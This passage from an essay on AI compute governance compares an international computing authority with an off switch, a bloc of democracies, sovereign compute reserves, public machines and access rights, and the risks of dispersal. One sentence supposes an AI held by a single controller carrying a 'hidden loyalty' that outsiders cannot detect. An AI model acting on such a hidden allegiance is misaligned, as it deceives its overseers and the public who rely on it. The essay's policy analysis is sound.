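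The proposal would also let any group of about 30% of the members switch off computing anywhere in the system. With 20 members, six could do it. At least 15 would have to collude to protect a dangerous project, because the other five couldn't activate the switch. But six members could also threaten to shut everything down unless they got what they wanted, and a powerful country might control six votes by pressuring its allies. As a last resort, states could attack the data centres, which the authority would build far from cities. Only countries with suitable weapons would have that protection.

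The model for this authority is the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up after the Second World War. An independent executive supervised their coal and steel industries, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. National governments could also restrain the executive, as they did in 1959 when they refused it emergency powers to deal with a glut of coal.

An earlier attempt to pool a more dangerous technology failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the most dangerous parts of nuclear development, and that countries facing punishment have no veto to block it. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. Neither side would accept the risk of waiting for the other. Computing is harder to pool in one way, because companies use the same machines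 for ordinary business and for dangerous research.

### A bloc of democracies

A group of democracies could pool computing without waiting for China to agree. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Anthropic's later essay about 2028 and *The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, also argue for a bloc of democracies.

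The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands together already hold most of the machines and the main chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Voters in these countries can remove their governments, and their courts and newspapers can expose abuses.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this proposal. Restrictions on chips weaken its Chinese competitors, and governments trying to stay ahead of China would be good customers. But it has lost military business by refusing some of the Pentagon's demands, so it doesn't just recommend whatever would please the American government.

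Countries outside the bloc could see it as very much like the coalition in the original scenario. It would have over three-quarters of the world's AI compute, and their citizens couldn't vote its leaders out. A poor democracy might also have to accept the bloc's terms because it couldn't afford its own machines. China would have strong reasons to build faster or sabotage the bloc's projects, especially if the bloc was openly seeking military superiority.

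The members wouldn't be equal either. If the bloc had 85% of the world's AI compute, the United States, with 72% of the world's total, would hold about 85% of the bloc's share. The other members could refuse to supply new machines or parts, but that would take months or years to have much effect. The United States could cut off their access to AI within hours, as it did to foreigners in the Fable case.

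Governments may also care more about whether a partner is useful than whether it is democratic. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership with countries including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom to protect the AI supply chain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the following month. Both are monarchies, but they have money and energy for data centres.

### What does sovereign compute cost?

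Countries that don't want to depend on any bloc can build their own computing capacity. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) discusses a Bloomberg report that China is preparing a five-year, RMB 2 trillion ($295 billion) plan to build a national network of data centres with at least 80% Chinese chips. The plan would cost about $59 billion a year, nearly as much as two Abilene campuses. Trivium China calls the total "peanuts" and notes that Chinese officials announced a similar figure in January 2025.

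The European Union announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It later said there would be up to five. Five sites would hold about half a million chips. If these were like the chips at Abilene, they would equal about 1.27 million H100s, only a quarter more than the Abilene campus alone. Europe would still depend on Nvidia if it used those chips, and on American operators if they ran the sites.

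French President Emmanuel Macron has called on states to pool their resources. Based on their 18% share, countries other than the United States and China had the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. This is twice as much as OpenAI used, but much of it is under American control. Richardson and colleagues found what share of data-centre projects abroad American companies operate. If the same share applies to these machines, companies from other countries operate the equivalent of only 0.6 to 1.9 million H100s. The range is wide because many of the projects have no known operator.

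A country needs far less computing to protect its essential services than to compete with OpenAI. The Abilene data centre's cost works out at about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 of them would cost a little over $300 million. At Epoch AI's median estimate of 15 AI workers per H100, those chips could do the work of about 150,000 people, although the low estimate is 8,000. The country would also need a good open-weight model, engineers and replacement chips every few years. Such a reserve would be cheap insurance for a country like Belgium but expensive for Malawi, which might want to share one with its neighbours.

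### Public machines and rights of access

Public computing can also help people who would otherwise have to rent from the largest companies. The United Kingdom's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips for researchers. India has gathered about 38,000 chips and subsidises their use, so start-ups and universities pay roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, India's programme would have about 0.2% of the world's AI compute.

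Some governments instead give researchers credits to spend with commercial cloud providers. Sastry and colleagues explain that this is quicker because it needs no new institution, but can strengthen the largest providers. The American research programme launched in 2024 relies partly on computing from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Researchers who depend on these companies may hesitate to investigate them, yet independent checks on companies' claims are one of the best reasons to fund public machines.

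Competition law can reduce private owners' power without any new construction. If regulators split each of the five hyperscalers into two equal companies, their contribution to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would halve from about 1,240 to 620. But the index by country would stay at about 5,300, because the machines would still be in the same places. Breaking up Google would give an American start-up another possible supplier, but it wouldn't protect a French hospital from American sanctions.

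Authorities have mostly tried milder measures. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to make switching easier, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. In July 2025 Britain's competition authority found that the cloud market was not working well and recommended a closer investigation of Amazon and Microsoft. These measures help customers switch providers but do little for anyone whom every provider refuses to serve.

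A right of access would go further. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose treating parts of the AI industry like railways or telephone networks, which often had to serve customers on equal terms. They would also separate some businesses, so that a cloud provider couldn't favour its own AI over a customer's. Such a rule might have protected Windsurf when Anthropic cut most of its access, but it wouldn't have helped Fable's users, because the order came from the government that would have enforced their rights.

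### Would dispersal make AI more dangerous?

The more people have powerful AI, the more likely it is that one of them will use it to cause a disaster. Suppose each holder has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a year. With five holders, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.5%. With a thousand, it is

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

These numbers are invented, and most small holders couldn't do as much harm as a large one. Having many holders also means more people working on defences. But the calculation explains why safety researchers who fear concentrated power may also oppose giving everyone the best models.

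Open-weight models are the clearest case, because their developers can't stop people from removing the safeguards. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expects terrorists would use such models to engineer pandemics if Plan A didn't ban new ones. One of the plan's authors thinks this would probably happen eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes. He also says Plan A would work reasonably well without the ban. If he is right, the plan could drop one of its most centralising measures.

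Secret abuse by a single controller is dangerous too. If a company or an international authority had the only powerful AI, outsiders might be unable to detect or resist a hidden loyalty in it. Dispersal makes it more likely that somebody will misuse AI, but also that others can stop them.

### Comparing the options

These proposals are easier to compare by asking who could use the controls and who could stop them.

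| Option | Who can switch computing off | Who can see its use | Who can remove the controllers | What happens if one party cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The United States and China, for each other's new machines | Both governments; the public can see research | American voters and courts, but few people in China and nobody elsewhere | The rival can destroy machines, at great cost to itself |
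| MIRI's agreement | The governments that enforce it | Inspectors, for anything above 16 H100s | Voters in member democracies | Others can punish the cheat, but hidden machines matter more |
| International authority | The authority, or about 30% of its members | The authority, for nearly all advanced AI | Member governments | The cheat loses access, and strong states can attack its machines |
| Bloc of democracies | Mainly the United States | Providers and member governments | Voters in member countries | Allies can withhold parts, but slowly |
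| Dispersal | Each owner, operator and host government | Mostly the owner and its provider | Customers can leave, and voters can replace public owners | Others keep their machines, but may not notice the danger |

Pooling's main strength is that it reveals dangerous projects, and its main weakness is that ordinary people have little power to remove those in charge. An off switch would stop the machines but leave the same people in charge. Even the international authority answers to governments, some of which don't answer to their own people. Someone in Kenya whose access it cut off would have to persuade the Kenyan government to complain, and then hope that enough other governments agreed.

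Spreading computing out protects such a person better, provided that Kenya has machines it can run by itself. But even a modest reserve conflicts with the strictest controls. Ten thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ training operations in about three days, breaking MIRI's limit. In less than ten months they could reach 10²⁶. A Biden administration order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report training runs above that threshold.

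Limits on the connections between chips might ease this conflict. They could let a country run many copies of an existing model on its reserve of chips while making it much harder to train a large new one. The country could then keep its hospitals and ministries working if a supplier cut it off. It would still need someone else to train its models, and it would have to let inspectors check the connections without giving them a way to turn the machines off.
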